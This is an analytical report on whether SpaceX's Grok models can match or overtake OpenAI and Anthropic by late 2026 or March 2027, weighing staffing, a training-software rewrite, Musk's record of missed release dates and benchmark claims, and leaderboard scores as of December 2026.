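Much of the knowledge about training models is hard to write down. An experienced researcher has a sense of which results from small experiments will hold in a large run, and a wrong guess can waste weeks of computing. xAI lost many people with that experience. *xAI* (Zou, 2026) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who had led research on the early Grok, left in July 2025 to start an investment firm. BestHub's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* reported that many of the other founders had also left by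 the time SpaceX dissolved xAI as a separate company.

SpaceX replaced them partly with people from Cursor. Two of Cursor's senior engineering leaders, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, joined xAI in February 2026 and reported directly to Musk, according to The American Bazaar. Cursor's team then trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. SpaceX has also moved engineers from its Starlink and Starship programmes to AI. These engineers will probably help most with building data centres and writing fast, reliable software, and less at first with choosing what to train.

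Grok's biggest improvement of the year, from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, came after the departures. But the loss of experienced researchers may matter more once SpaceX has no more methods to copy from its rivals.

### Rewriting the software

Until 2026 SpaceXAI trained its models with JAX, a Google library that turns mathematical descriptions into instructions for chips. It ran the models with SGLang, a free program that handles many requests at once. SpaceX has replaced both with its own systems, written in C and C++, languages that give programmers closer control over a chip's memory and timing.

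The gain could be large because the old software apparently used the chips inefficiently. The AI-generated gentic.news article *xAI Drops JAX, Builds Custom C Training Framework After <10% MFU* cites SemiAnalysis for the claim that SpaceX's JAX system achieved less than 10% of the chips' full speed. Meta reported about 40% when it trained its Llama 3 model in 2024. The 15-day training run described earlier assumed 30%; at 10%, it would take 45 days. Running at 10% instead of 30% loses two thirds of the useful work, which is more than SpaceX loses by renting out chips, since Anthropic and Google together rent at most a little over half of them.

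Musk has said that the new system can make training ten times faster, according to BestHub's *SpaceX Switches Large‑Model Training Stack from JAX to C, Claiming Ten‑fold Speedup*. If the old system ran the chips at 10% of their theoretical speed, the new one would have to run them at 100%, which doesn't happen in practice. His figure is possible if the old system ran them at only 4%, or if he also counted a switch to a less precise number format. A threefold or fourfold gain is more plausible.

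Even that wouldn't make every stage of training three times as fast. If generating attempts takes 70% of the time in reinforcement learning, and new software triples the speed of that part alone, the whole process runs about 1.9 times as fast (1 / (0.3 + 0.7/3)).

New software also brings new faults. Thousands of people use JAX and SGLang and report errors in them, but SpaceX has to find the errors in its new software itself. Some errors make the model slightly worse without crashing the training run, so they can go unnoticed for weeks. On 10 November Musk said the rewrite was one reason Grok 4.8 had taken longer, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He added that the model's scores were rising but that it didn't yet impress him.

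Of all the changes, the rewrite best fits Musk's talk of a second derivative, since it would make every later experiment and training run faster. But it is a one-time gain, so it can't keep SpaceX accelerating for six months. If OpenAI and Anthropic already use their chips well, it only lets SpaceX match their efficiency.

### AI that helps to build AI

SpaceX already uses Grok and other AI agents to speed up its research. For Grok 4.5, Cursor's engineers specified a problem and how to check its solution, and large groups of agents then built, tested and refined a practice environment for it. Cursor says that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. SpaceX reportedly used Grok Build to write the replacement for JAX.

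This could accelerate Grok's progress, because each model helps to make the next one. But OpenAI and Anthropic can do the same with better models. Suppose each company's speed of progress is proportional to the ability of its best model, and SpaceX and a rival with a better model both improve by 5% a month. Both would accelerate, and the gap between them would grow by a third in six months. SpaceX would benefit more from the feedback only if it got more research out of its weaker model than its rivals got out of their stronger ones.

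### What could give SpaceX a lead by March?

To lead, SpaceX needs an advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic can't match within six months. Its engineering records are one such advantage, but they are too narrow to put Grok ahead in general ability. Cursor's data, larger models and better reinforcement learning could improve Grok more broadly, but OpenAI and Anthropic have their own versions of all three. Experienced researchers could also find a new method, but nobody can plan when that will happen.

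SpaceX's most plausible route to the lead is a much larger model, trained efficiently on the new software with Cursor's data and well-designed tasks. Grok 4.8 is a weak candidate for that model because it is only a fifth larger than Grok 4.7. Grok 5 is a better candidate because, according to BestHub, it was already training on the C system.

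## How have Musk's earlier predictions about Grok turned out?

Of the release dates Musk forecast for Grok models before his posts of 24 September 2026, at least eleven have passed, and he met one of them. He also claimed six times that a Grok model was, or soon would be, the best in the world. Of the five claims that can already be judged, outside tests at the time supported one and partly supported another. He was more accurate in June 2026, when he compared Grok 4.5, then almost finished, with one rival.

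### Release dates

In the table, the deadline is the last day of the window Musk gave, and a forecast counts as met only if people outside the company could use the model by then. Grok 5 is still unreleased, so its delay is counted up to 6 December 2026.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Grok 3 at "end of year" | 31 December 2024 | Out on 17 February 2025 | 48 days |
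| 13 February 2025 | Grok 3 in a matter of weeks | No exact date | Out on 17 February 2025 | None |
| 2025 | Grok 5 by the end of the year | 31 December 2025 | Not out | 340 days so far |
| Late 2025 | Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 | 31 March 2026 | Not out | 250 days so far |
| 7 December 2025 | Grok 4.20 in "3 or 4 weeks" | 4 January 2026 | Out in February 2026 | 4 to 8 weeks |
| About 1 May 2026 | Grok 4.4 in two to three weeks | 22 May 2026 | Skipped | – |
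| About 1 May 2026 | Grok 4.5 in four to five weeks | 5 June 2026 | Out on 8 July 2026 | 33 days |
| 25 May 2026 | The same model in two to three weeks | 15 June 2026 | Out on 8 July 2026 | 23 days |
| Late June 2026 | A new model trained from scratch every month | Monthly until December | Two at most by December | Missed |
| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.7 in three to four weeks | 9 September 2026 | Out on 21 September 2026 | 12 days |
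| Early September 2026 | Grok 4.7 on 12 September | 12 September 2026 | Out on 21 September 2026 | 9 days |
| By August 2026 | Grok 5 before the end of 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Not out | Not yet due |

Musk met only one of his dates for Grok, and it was the easiest. On 13 February 2025, Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI’s ‘Scary Smart’ Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* reported his forecast that Grok 3 would arrive within weeks, and xAI launched it four days later. His original date for the model was much too early, because xAI was still in pretraining, the first phase of training, when that date arrived. Pretraining finished in early January 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *How Grok 3 Chatbot Stack Up Against OpenAI, DeepSeek* (2025).

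Grok 5 has the worst record. xAI first planned to launch it at the end of 2025, according to the trade publication R&D World. It then moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). By August the target was the end of 2026, according to CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models. On 10 November 2026 Musk said that Grok 5 might take another two or three months, which would probably miss that target too.

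The name "Grok 5" also doesn't refer to a fixed design. In November 2025 Musk described a model with 6 trillion parameters. In April 2026 he said that Colossus 2 was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, and 凤凰网 notes that he didn't say which would become Grok 5. SpaceX could have met one of its dates by calling a smaller model Grok 5, so part of the delay comes from choosing to wait for a better model.

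Grok 4.20 was late even though a working version existed when Musk announced the release date. *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that the model had already made a 12% profit in Alpha Arena, a simulated stock-trading contest in which OpenAI's and Google's models lost money.

In spring 2026 Musk published a release schedule that MindStudio's *xAI's Grok Roadmap* (2026) called his most specific yet. It listed Grok 4.4, with 1 trillion parameters, for May and Grok 4.5 for about two weeks later. SpaceX skipped Grok 4.4 and went straight from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5. In late May, according to Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026), Musk said the model behind Grok 4.5 had finished training and would be out in two to three weeks. It came out more than six weeks after he said this.

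Grok 3 also launched about six weeks after its pretraining ended. Two cases allow only a rough check of Musk's December deadline, but if the same interval applies, SpaceX would have to finish pretraining by about 10 November to release a model on 24 December.

Musk's most ambitious prediction on the list was that SpaceX would release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year. He made it in late June, according to 凤凰网's *我看错了Anthropic！骂了大半年，马斯克突然改口* (2026). SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July, Grok 4.6 in August and Grok 4.7 in September, but it built Grok 4.6 from Grok 4.5 rather than from scratch, and no new version reached general release in October or November. That makes two qualifying models in five months, or three if Musk meant only that SpaceX would train a model each month, because Grok 4.8 would then count.

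Musk said Grok 4.7 "should be ready" in three to four weeks, according to Newsquawk's *SpaceX (SPCX) CEO Musk says Grok 4.7 is significantly better than 4.6*. "Ready" could mean finished rather than released, though the date he later gave, 12 September, was for the release. Newsquawk, a news service for traders, called his record of aggressive timelines "well established" and advised giving such comments little weight until the product ships.

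### How late is typical?

Musk met one of the eleven forecasts, or 9%. Several of them concern the same model, so the results can also be counted by model. He gave dates for six models (Grok 3, 4.20, 4.4, 4.5, 4.7 and 5), and none arrived by the first date the table lists for it.

Six forecasts ended in a late release, with a median delay of just under four weeks. That figure leaves out the two Grok 5 delays because their final lengths are unknown. Including them raises the median to between four and six weeks, depending on which day in February Grok 4.20 came out. This range holds however late Grok 5 is, because both of its delays are already longer than all the others.

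A delay of four weeks is small for a forecast made half a year ahead and large for one made three weeks ahead. A fairer measure is

overrun = time the release actually took / longest time Musk allowed

On about 1 May, Musk allowed at most 35 days for Grok 4.5, and SpaceX took 68, or 1.9 times as long. Across the six late releases, this ratio ranged from 1.3, for the first Grok 3 forecast, to between 2 and 3, for Grok 4.20. The median was 1.9, so a late Grok model typically took almost twice the longest time Musk had given it.

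If the same thing happened to his September forecast, SpaceX would take nearly six months to match Fable or GPT-6 instead of the three he allowed, and would do so in mid-March 2027. According to his second post, it should be about to take the lead by then.

### Claims to be the best

Musk's claims of rank need a separate table, because a model can be late and still be the best, or punctual and mediocre.

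| Date of claim | Claim | Outside evidence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Grok 3 the most powerful AI "by every metric" by December | Not out in December | No |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 the "smartest" AI on Earth | First in users' votes, sixth on the ECI | Partly |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 "the smartest AI in the world" | First on the Intelligence Index, within a point of first on the ECI | Yes |
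| November 2025 | Grok 5 to be the smartest by every measure | Not out | Open |
| March 2026 | xAI to "catch up this year" | Due by 31 December 2026 | Open |
| March 2026 | xAI far ahead of everyone by 2029 | Due in 2029 | Open |
| June 2026 | Grok 4.5 close to Claude Opus | Two points behind Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index | Yes |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 "objectively #1" | Behind two Anthropic models on the Intelligence Index | No |
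| August 2026 | Grok 4.7 to "exceed all current models" | Level with Opus 5.0 at best, by Musk's own ranking | No |

There was evidence for Musk's prediction about Grok 3. Capacity Media's *Grok 3 shatters AI benchmarks as Musk’s xAI takes aim at OpenAI* reported that an early version was the first model to reach 1,400 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The runner-up had 1,385. Under the usual Elo formula, voters would prefer Grok 3 about 52% of the time. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* judged it state of the art on some important benchmarks among the models then available, but added that better models were known to exist.

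Grok 3 did less well on fixed tests. Epoch AI's *Grok 3* gives the model an ECI score of 138 and ranks it sixth of 102 at its release, which Epoch dates to April 2025. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI's o1 had scored almost 143 the previous December. Epoch probably tested Grok 3 without its reasoning mode, since it recorded 68% on the science test GPQA Diamond and xAI had reported 85% with reasoning switched on. That could account for much of the gap with o1. "Smartest on Earth" was an exaggeration, though Grok 3 was close enough to the best models for people to argue about the claim.

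At Grok 4's launch on 9 July 2025, Musk said, "This is the smartest AI in the world" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). This time, fixed tests supported the claim. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported that the model ranked first on the Intelligence Index, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. It also led the publicly available models on two versions of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. The foundation that runs ARC-AGI did the testing itself, using questions that xAI had never seen.

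xAI's own headline result was weaker evidence. Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions, when it worked alone. It reached 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% in a version that ran several copies of the model together. Scientific American gives 26.9% for Gemini and 24.9% for OpenAI's o3, both with tools. So Grok 4 led clearly when it had the same help, but xAI had run the tests, and the results weren't on the exam's public leaderboard.

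Grok 4 did worse in the arena, where users vote, than on fixed tests. It only tied for third, behind models from Google and OpenAI, and Futurism's *Leaderboard of Legends* concluded that it clearly fell short of Musk's claim. Grok 3 had shown the opposite pattern, with good votes and poor results on fixed tests. Someone who chose the measure for each model afterwards could therefore confirm both of Musk's claims or reject both. The September forecast should be judged on fixed tests, and by that standard he was right about Grok 4 and wrong about Grok 3.

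Musk was right only briefly. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 days after Grok 4 came out, and GPT-5 scored about three points higher on the ECI.

Musk's two claims from August 2026 did worse. Anthropic had two models more capable than Grok 4.6, and Musk's own ranking of 14 September, a week before Grok 4.7 was released, contradicted his claim for that model. With the claim for Grok 5 still open, one of the five claims of first place is supported, or two if the votes for Grok 3 are enough evidence.

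### "Catch up this year"

On 14 March 2026, Musk predicted that xAI, the developer of Grok, would catch up with its rivals that year and that by 2029 it would be so far ahead that people would need the James Webb Space Telescope to see who was second (Teslarati, *Elon Musk teases crazy outlook for xAI against its competitors*, 2026). He was replying to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who had put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a virtual tie for first place, with xAI and Meta about seven months behind.

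The deadline for the first part of that forecast is 31 December 2026, one week after the deadline for matching Fable or GPT-6. So in September Musk was mostly repeating a date he had set six months earlier. His forecast that SpaceX would lead by March 2027 was new and far bolder than anything he had said in the spring, when he put a commanding lead three years away.

Musk didn't push the catch-up date back, which counts in his favour. But there was little sign of Grok catching up in the meantime. When Grok 4.5 came out in July, it was still seven or eight months behind on Epoch's scale, about the same gap Wildeford had estimated in March.

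### "I was clearly wrong"

Musk's worst forecast about the AI race was about Anthropic. On 23 September 2025, a year and a day before he predicted that SpaceX would take the lead, he wrote that it had never been possible for Anthropic to win.

Rankings at the time seemed to support him. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's best model at that point, Opus 4.1, a score of 144, compared with 147 for Grok 4 and 150 for GPT-5. Six days later, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, which matched Grok 4.

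Musk kept attacking Anthropic for months. In January 2026 he joked that it was fated to become "misanthropic". In February, after it raised $30 billion, he accused it of stealing training data on a massive scale and called it hypocritical, and in March he asked whether any company was more hypocritical. 凤凰网, which lists these remarks, also reports that in January he complained that Anthropic had cut off xAI engineers' access to Claude's newest coding features, but admitted that it had made something special in coding.

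Musk reversed his position on 9 July 2026, the day after SpaceX launched Grok 4.5. A user on X had suggested that Musk could "kill" Anthropic because it depended on computing power rented from SpaceX. *'I was clearly wrong'* reports that Musk replied, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic," and named the company as the current leader.

凤凰网 asks whether he changed his mind because he had become Anthropic's landlord. The rent gave him a good reason to be polite, but he was also right, because Anthropic's Fable 5 had led the Intelligence Index since June. He conceded first place and admitted a mistake the day after his own launch, which politeness to a tenant did not require.

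In 2025 Musk made the mistake of looking at where Anthropic stood and ignoring how fast it might improve. When he predicted in September 2026 that SpaceX would come from behind to lead, he again said nothing about how fast its rivals would improve.

Anthropic's rise also shows that such comebacks happen. In the ten months between Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, its best ECI score rose by nearly 17 points, or about 20 a year, which took it from almost six points behind OpenAI to roughly level. To match GPT-6 Astra by 24 December, SpaceX needs to gain about 22 points a year, slightly faster than Anthropic did in the year that proved Musk wrong. To lead in March, it needs to gain about 28 a year, which is considerably faster.

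### Where Musk was right

In late June 2026 Musk said that Grok 4.5, then in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, was close to Claude Opus and might beat it. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reported the comparison ten days before the launch. Outside tests largely supported his claim. Grok 4.5 came within two points of Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) also reported a score of 76 on a separate index of coding agents, on par with GPT-5.5 and just below Fable 5, at a small fraction of the price. Epoch's scale placed Grok 4.5 lower, closer to Opus 4.7, the previous version.

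Unlike in the failed forecasts, Musk named a rival instead of claiming first place, and he already had test results for the model. His September forecast of a match with Fable or GPT-6 also names rivals, but he may not have had test results, since he said he expected to *have* such a model in two to three months. His forecast of a lead claims first place, and he made it without test results.

xAI also built its first large data centre unusually fast. On 22 July 2024, a year after launching the company, Musk announced that 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis had started training. That was the cluster that trained Grok 3. The model still missed its date by seven weeks, so even very fast construction didn't make Musk's forecast for the model reliable.

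### Using the record as a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. It is a good starting point for judging a forecast because details of the new case, such as a promising model or a confident chief executive, were usually present in the earlier cases too.

The simplest base rate here is one in eleven. With so few cases, however, the raw share is too extreme. Had Musk missed all eleven dates, it would imply that he could never meet one. A common correction is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

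estimate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

That gives 2/13, or about 15%. Counting by model, with no successes in six, it gives 1/8, or about 13%.

Neither figure is precise. If the eleven forecasts were independent, a standard 95% interval for the true rate would run from almost zero to 41%. The real uncertainty is greater because the forecasts aren't independent. One problem with Grok 5 made two of them fail.

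The 15% is also only a starting estimate. Suppose SpaceX shows a test result that would be twice as likely if it were going to meet the deadline as if it weren't. The odds of 2 to 11 become 4 to 11, and the probability rises to about 27%. Bad news lowers it in the same way. But if slow reinforcement learning runs are the usual reason Grok models are late, the base rate already partly reflects them, and giving another slow run full weight would count the same evidence twice.

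Musk's earlier predictions about Grok are better evidence about release dates than about quality, and his September forecast depends on both. SpaceX could release a model on 23 December that falls well short of GPT-6 Astra, or delay a good one until January to fix its faults, as it delayed Grok 4.7 for nine days. The chance that a model is both good enough and on time can't be higher than the chance of either alone.

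Vague wording makes Musk's record harder to score. At the Grok 4 launch, he suggested that the model might discover new technologies by the end of 2025 and perhaps "new physics" by the end of 2026, according to Scientific American. A generous reader could count almost any result as a new technology. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that in April 2024 he guessed AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. That forecast covered the whole industry, and Musk gave no way to test it. It is reasonable to leave such statements out of the tables, but including them could raise or lower the success rate.

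A bigger problem is that journalists write about missed deadlines more often than punctual releases, so a list built from news reports will contain too many failures. For example, the list has no forecast for Grok 4.6, which came out only 35 days after Grok 4.5 and may well have been on time. If the list is missing three forecasts that Musk met, his true record is four in fourteen, or 29%, which is much better than 9% but still poor.

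The Information wrote at the end of 2025 that Musk had a long record of setting aggressive deadlines that his other companies don't meet. Morris mentions self-driving Teslas, which Musk had said for years were imminent, and a flight to Mars that he had first promised by 2024. These cases are evidence of Musk's optimism but reveal little about how long it takes to train a model. OpenAI, a closer comparison, was struggling to launch GPT-5 when Grok 4 came out, as Hetzner noted, so some of Grok's lateness is normal for the industry.

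Musk's record may also be out of date, since SpaceX has more chips and different engineers than xAI had in 2024. The delays got shorter, from seven weeks for Grok 3 to less than two for Grok 4.7, but much of that improvement comes from Musk forecasting over shorter periods. Grok 4.7 took 1.4 times as long as he allowed in August, which is proportionally a slightly larger overrun than Grok 3's.

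## Has SpaceX released a model at the level of GPT-6 or Claude Fable?

No. As of 6 December 2026, 18 days before the first deadline, SpaceX's newest general model was Grok 4.7. It came out three days before Musk's forecast and scores 22 points below GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Its successor, Grok 4.8, was reportedly in testing with a limited group of users. Musk has said that Grok 4.8 isn't as good as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and that Grok 5 should be better.

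### What SpaceX has released since the forecast

SpaceX's AI division, which has begun using the name SpaceXSI, keeps a public log of changes for developers who pay to use Grok in their own software. The log, *Release Notes* (2026), introduces Grok 4.7 on 21 September as a "frontier model for coding, agentic tasks, and knowledge work". The later entries are minor by comparison. SpaceX added a way to trace policy violations to individual end users on 25 September, a new voice model on 14 October and custom content rules on 27 October, and it retired an old image model on 2 November.

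The log alone isn't enough to answer the question, because SpaceX last updated it on 13 November and some models reach customers in other ways. It omits Grok 4.3 and lists Grok 4.20 on 10 March, although that model came out in February. It also mentions a faster version of Grok 4.7 that SpaceX sells only through Cursor and Grok Build. Some customers could therefore be using a new model that developers can't yet buy.

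*Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026), an article on a German smart-home site, reported on 6 December that Grok 4.7 was still the newest text model in the log. SpaceX had given no price, model ID or benchmark results for Grok 4.8. Schock relied mainly on TestingCatalog, a site that tracks unannounced AI features, and says he uses AI tools for research and writing.

A week earlier, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026), a consultant's newsletter, had also found no public release. The newsletter isn't very reliable, since it presents a price cut for Grok's tools as recent news when SpaceX's log dates the cut to November 2025. But a full release of Grok 4.8 would have been hard to miss. SpaceX published benchmark results with each of its last three models, and Artificial Analysis scored Grok 4.6 on the day it came out.

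Musk evidently didn't think Grok 4.7 met his forecast, even though it beat Fable 5.1 on three of the seven tests in SpaceX's own table. Grok 4.7 was already out when he predicted that SpaceX would have such a model in two to three months. Ten days before the forecast, he had also ranked Grok 4.7 below both Astra and Fable.

### The delays to Grok 4.8

On 14 September Musk said that Grok 4.8 would finish training that week and start reinforcement learning, according to IT之家. He must have used "training" to mean pretraining. On that schedule, the base model would have been ready by 20 September, four days before the forecast.

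SpaceX launched Grok Bot on 11 August. The service gives customers AI agents that have their own cloud computer and can carry out routine work. According to Schock, Musk said in early October that most requests to the service were simple and that an especially fast variant of Grok 4.8 would handle them. The German wording leaves it unclear whether the variant was already in use or only planned. In either case, the performance of a variant chosen for speed is weak evidence of how the full model compares with Astra.

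On 10 November, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning, eight weeks after he had said that this phase was about to begin. EconoTimes reports that he called the model a major departure from Grok 4.7 but wasn't impressed with its current state.

There are at least three possible explanations for the eight weeks. Pretraining may have run late, it may have ended on time but before the next stage was ready, or reinforcement learning may have started in September and still been going on. Musk's account fits the second best. He blamed the delay partly on the software rewrite, and said the team had also extensively revised the worked examples used before reinforcement learning. Either job could have held up a finished base model.

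The explanation matters for the December deadline. If Grok 4.8 had been in reinforcement learning since September, it had probably made most of its gains from that phase by the time Musk said he wasn't impressed. If reinforcement learning had only just started, the model could still improve a lot. Musk said its test scores were rising, but gave no figures.

He also said on 10 November that some Grok Bot users would get access later that week. In mid-November he spoke of a soft rollout followed by one to two weeks of refinement, Schock writes. If the rollout began by 15 November, the refinement should have ended by 29 November, but no general release followed.

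The limited rollout seems to have begun. Big Hat Group, citing two other outlets, says several variants of Grok 4.8 were being tested through Grok Bot in late November. Such a test doesn't count as a release for judging the forecast, because most customers can't use the model and independent testers have no fixed version to score. It isn't clear which variant SpaceX would release as Grok 4.8.

By 6 December, 76 days had passed since the release of Grok 4.7, about twice the 35 and 40 days between the previous releases. Eleven weeks had also passed since the date by which Musk had expected pretraining to end. SpaceX released Grok 4.5 a little over six weeks after its pretraining ended.

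The latest suggested date, 9 December, is only a rumour. It comes from a teaser image on X that shows a large "9". The person who posted it took the number to mean 9 December, and TestingCatalog reported this reading, but Schock found no independent source to support it. SpaceX had not confirmed the date, and the number could mean something else, such as Grok 4.9.

If the rumour is right, Grok 4.8 will come out 15 days before the deadline, which is enough time for Artificial Analysis to test it. The model would need at least 55 points on the Intelligence Index to count as a match, 20 more than Grok 4.7 has.

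### "Not as good"

On 10 November, Musk said on X that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called "a masterpiece", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He also predicted that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months.

Taken literally, the first remark doesn't rule out success in December. Opus 5.5 scores 58 and a match requires 55, so a model that scored 55, 56 or 57 would be worse than Opus 5.5 and still pass. But that range is narrow, and someone whose model was that close to a "masterpiece" would probably have been more impressed with it.

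The remark is also more credible than most of what Musk says about Grok, because he had good reason to say the opposite. He runs a public company that is spending most of its investment budget on AI, and he was talking about its next product. He may have wanted to lower expectations so that the release would look better. But in September he had apparently overrated Grok 4.7 when he put it about level with Opus 5.0. If he was still overrating Grok in November, "not as good" understates the gap.

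But he was comparing an unfinished model with a finished one. Reinforcement learning can improve a model a lot in a few weeks, and nobody outside SpaceX knows how much of that training was left.

Schock reports that Musk also said SpaceX wasn't optimising Grok 4.8 for benchmarks. That is sensible, since a model tuned to well-known tests can disappoint people who use it for real work. But it would be a poor excuse for a low score, because most of the Intelligence Index now depends on private questions or answers. If Grok 4.8 were generally as capable as Astra, most of that ability should show up in its results.

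Musk thought Grok 4.9 might be the first SpaceX model to match his rivals, according to his 14 September ranking, which 凤凰网 reported. He did not expect Grok 4.8 to do so. For Grok 4.9 to meet the December deadline, SpaceX would have to release two models in 18 days. The shortest interval between its numbered releases this summer was 35 days. If Grok 4.8 came out on 9 December and Grok 4.9 followed 35 days later, Grok 4.9 would arrive on 13 January 2027.

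That leaves SpaceX two ways to release a matching model by 24 December. Grok 4.8 could be much better than Musk suggested in November, or SpaceX could skip ahead and release Grok 4.9 or Grok 5 early. It skipped Grok 4.4 in the spring, but Grok 4.5 was still late.

An unreleased version of Grok 5 that did as well as Astra in SpaceX's own tests would satisfy a literal reading of Musk's post. But in November he was still describing Grok 5 as a future model.

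Musk's estimate of when SpaceX will match Fable or GPT-6 has slipped. On 24 September, he gave the company two to three months to do so. On 10 November, 47 days later, he said that Grok 5 might take another two or three months, which means between about 10 January and 10 February 2027.

The new date is still at least six weeks before the second deadline. Grok 5 will be out by 24 March if it takes no more than about one and a half times the three months Musk allowed. Of his six earlier forecasts that ended in a late release, two overran by less than that. The typical one took almost twice as long as he had allowed, and a similar delay would put Grok 5's release in early May.

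### The target has moved

When Musk posted his prediction, the strongest public models were GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. By 27 October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had passed both. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert questions, Artificial Analysis measured scores of 68% for Opus 5.5, 64% for Astra and 60% for Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 also cost about a quarter less per task than Fable 5.1.

Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the index that day. Artificial Analysis did not mention Grok 4.7 in its announcement, but the score on its overview page for SpaceX's models shows roughly where Grok 4.7 ranks. The table leaves out models whose overall scores were not in the announcement, including those in fourth and fifth place.

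| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index, version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | 32 |

At least eight models scored higher than Grok 4.7, and SpaceX ranked fifth at best among developers. Grok 4.7 was one point behind Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, and three points ahead of the best models that anyone could download at the time.

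GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 points, exactly what Grok needs to match GPT-6 Astra. In October, Sol cost OpenAI's customers $1.27 per task, about a fifth of what GPT-6 Astra cost and a sixth of what Grok 4.7 costs at its highest setting. At its lowest effort setting, Sol scores 20 points lower, the same as Grok 4.7 at its best. If SpaceX matches GPT-6 Astra in December, OpenAI will have been selling that level of ability at the lower price for at least two months.

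Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, one day before Musk praised the weaker Opus 5.5. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and Epoch AI found that it roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

The figure of 169 is up from the 166 that Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra in September. A Grok model on that scale would now need 167 points to count as a match, instead of 164. Scores for older Grok models may have shifted too, so comparing Grok 4.5's earlier score of 153.9 with the new threshold would not show that SpaceX had fallen another three points behind.

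The best score rose by five points in the 67 days between GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September and Fable 5.2's on 9 November. That is about 27 points a year, nearly double the 14 points a year of the previous two years. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, particularly given Epoch AI's wide error ranges. The best score on 24 March will be about 179 if progress returns to its earlier pace, or about 184 if it continues at the autumn pace.

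This doesn't affect the December forecast if the target is the models Musk named, but it makes the March forecast harder to meet. With GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 out, Grok 4.7 was at least 27 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index in November, compared with 22 in September. A Grok 5 that narrowly beat Opus 5.5, as Musk hopes, would still trail both newer models.

Musk's forecast also depended on SpaceX's progress continuing to accelerate, and there is no public evidence yet that it has. SpaceX released no new general model in the ten weeks after the forecast, so its best public score did not rise, while the leaders kept their pace or sped up. SpaceX may have made faster progress internally, in which case a strong Grok 4.8 or Grok 5 would produce a sudden jump in its score.

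### What outsiders expected

Expectations for Grok were highest in August, just after the release of Grok 4.6. Axios wrote that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had "muscled their way back into AI's elite ranks". It noted that SpaceX and Meta had spent a long time in the second tier, and that a year earlier few people would have expected either company to offer such performance at such a price.

Benzinga's *Elon Musk May Have a New AI Powerhouse on His Hands* (2026) reported a forecast by Gene Munster, managing partner of Deepwater Asset Management. On 13 August, he predicted that Grok 4.7 and Grok 5 would put Grok at the top of Artificial Analysis's ranking by January. His forecast was bolder than the one Musk made six weeks later, which gave SpaceX until March.

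Munster is a fund manager, so he would gain from optimism about SpaceX if Deepwater held its stock. Benzinga does not mention whether it did. Either way, his reasons have not held up well.

The jump he cited, from eighth to fourth place with Grok 4.6, only won back places that Grok had lost. Grok 4.5 had also placed fourth when it came out on 8 July, and had apparently dropped to eighth within five weeks as other companies released new models. The rankings are better evidence that a place on this index lasts about a month unless a company keeps releasing better models.

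Munster also expected a boost from Cursor's data, which he thought SpaceX would use for the first time in Grok 4.7. But SpaceX had already used such data for Grok 4.5, so the scores that had impressed him probably already reflected much of the benefit.

He was about right on Grok 4.7, which he expected in about a month and which took 39 days. He was wrong to expect Grok 5 in November, because Musk was saying then that it needed another two or three months.

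Munster's and Axios's optimism was reasonable given the August figures. They could not have known that Artificial Analysis would switch to harder tests, on which Grok 4.6 is much further behind the leading models. Munster's forecast could still come true, but his deadline of "by January" now includes at most the first three weeks of the period in which Musk expects to release Grok 5, and the model would have to beat Fable 5.2 as soon as it came out.

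## How does trying to take the lead fit with Musk's support for slowing AI down?

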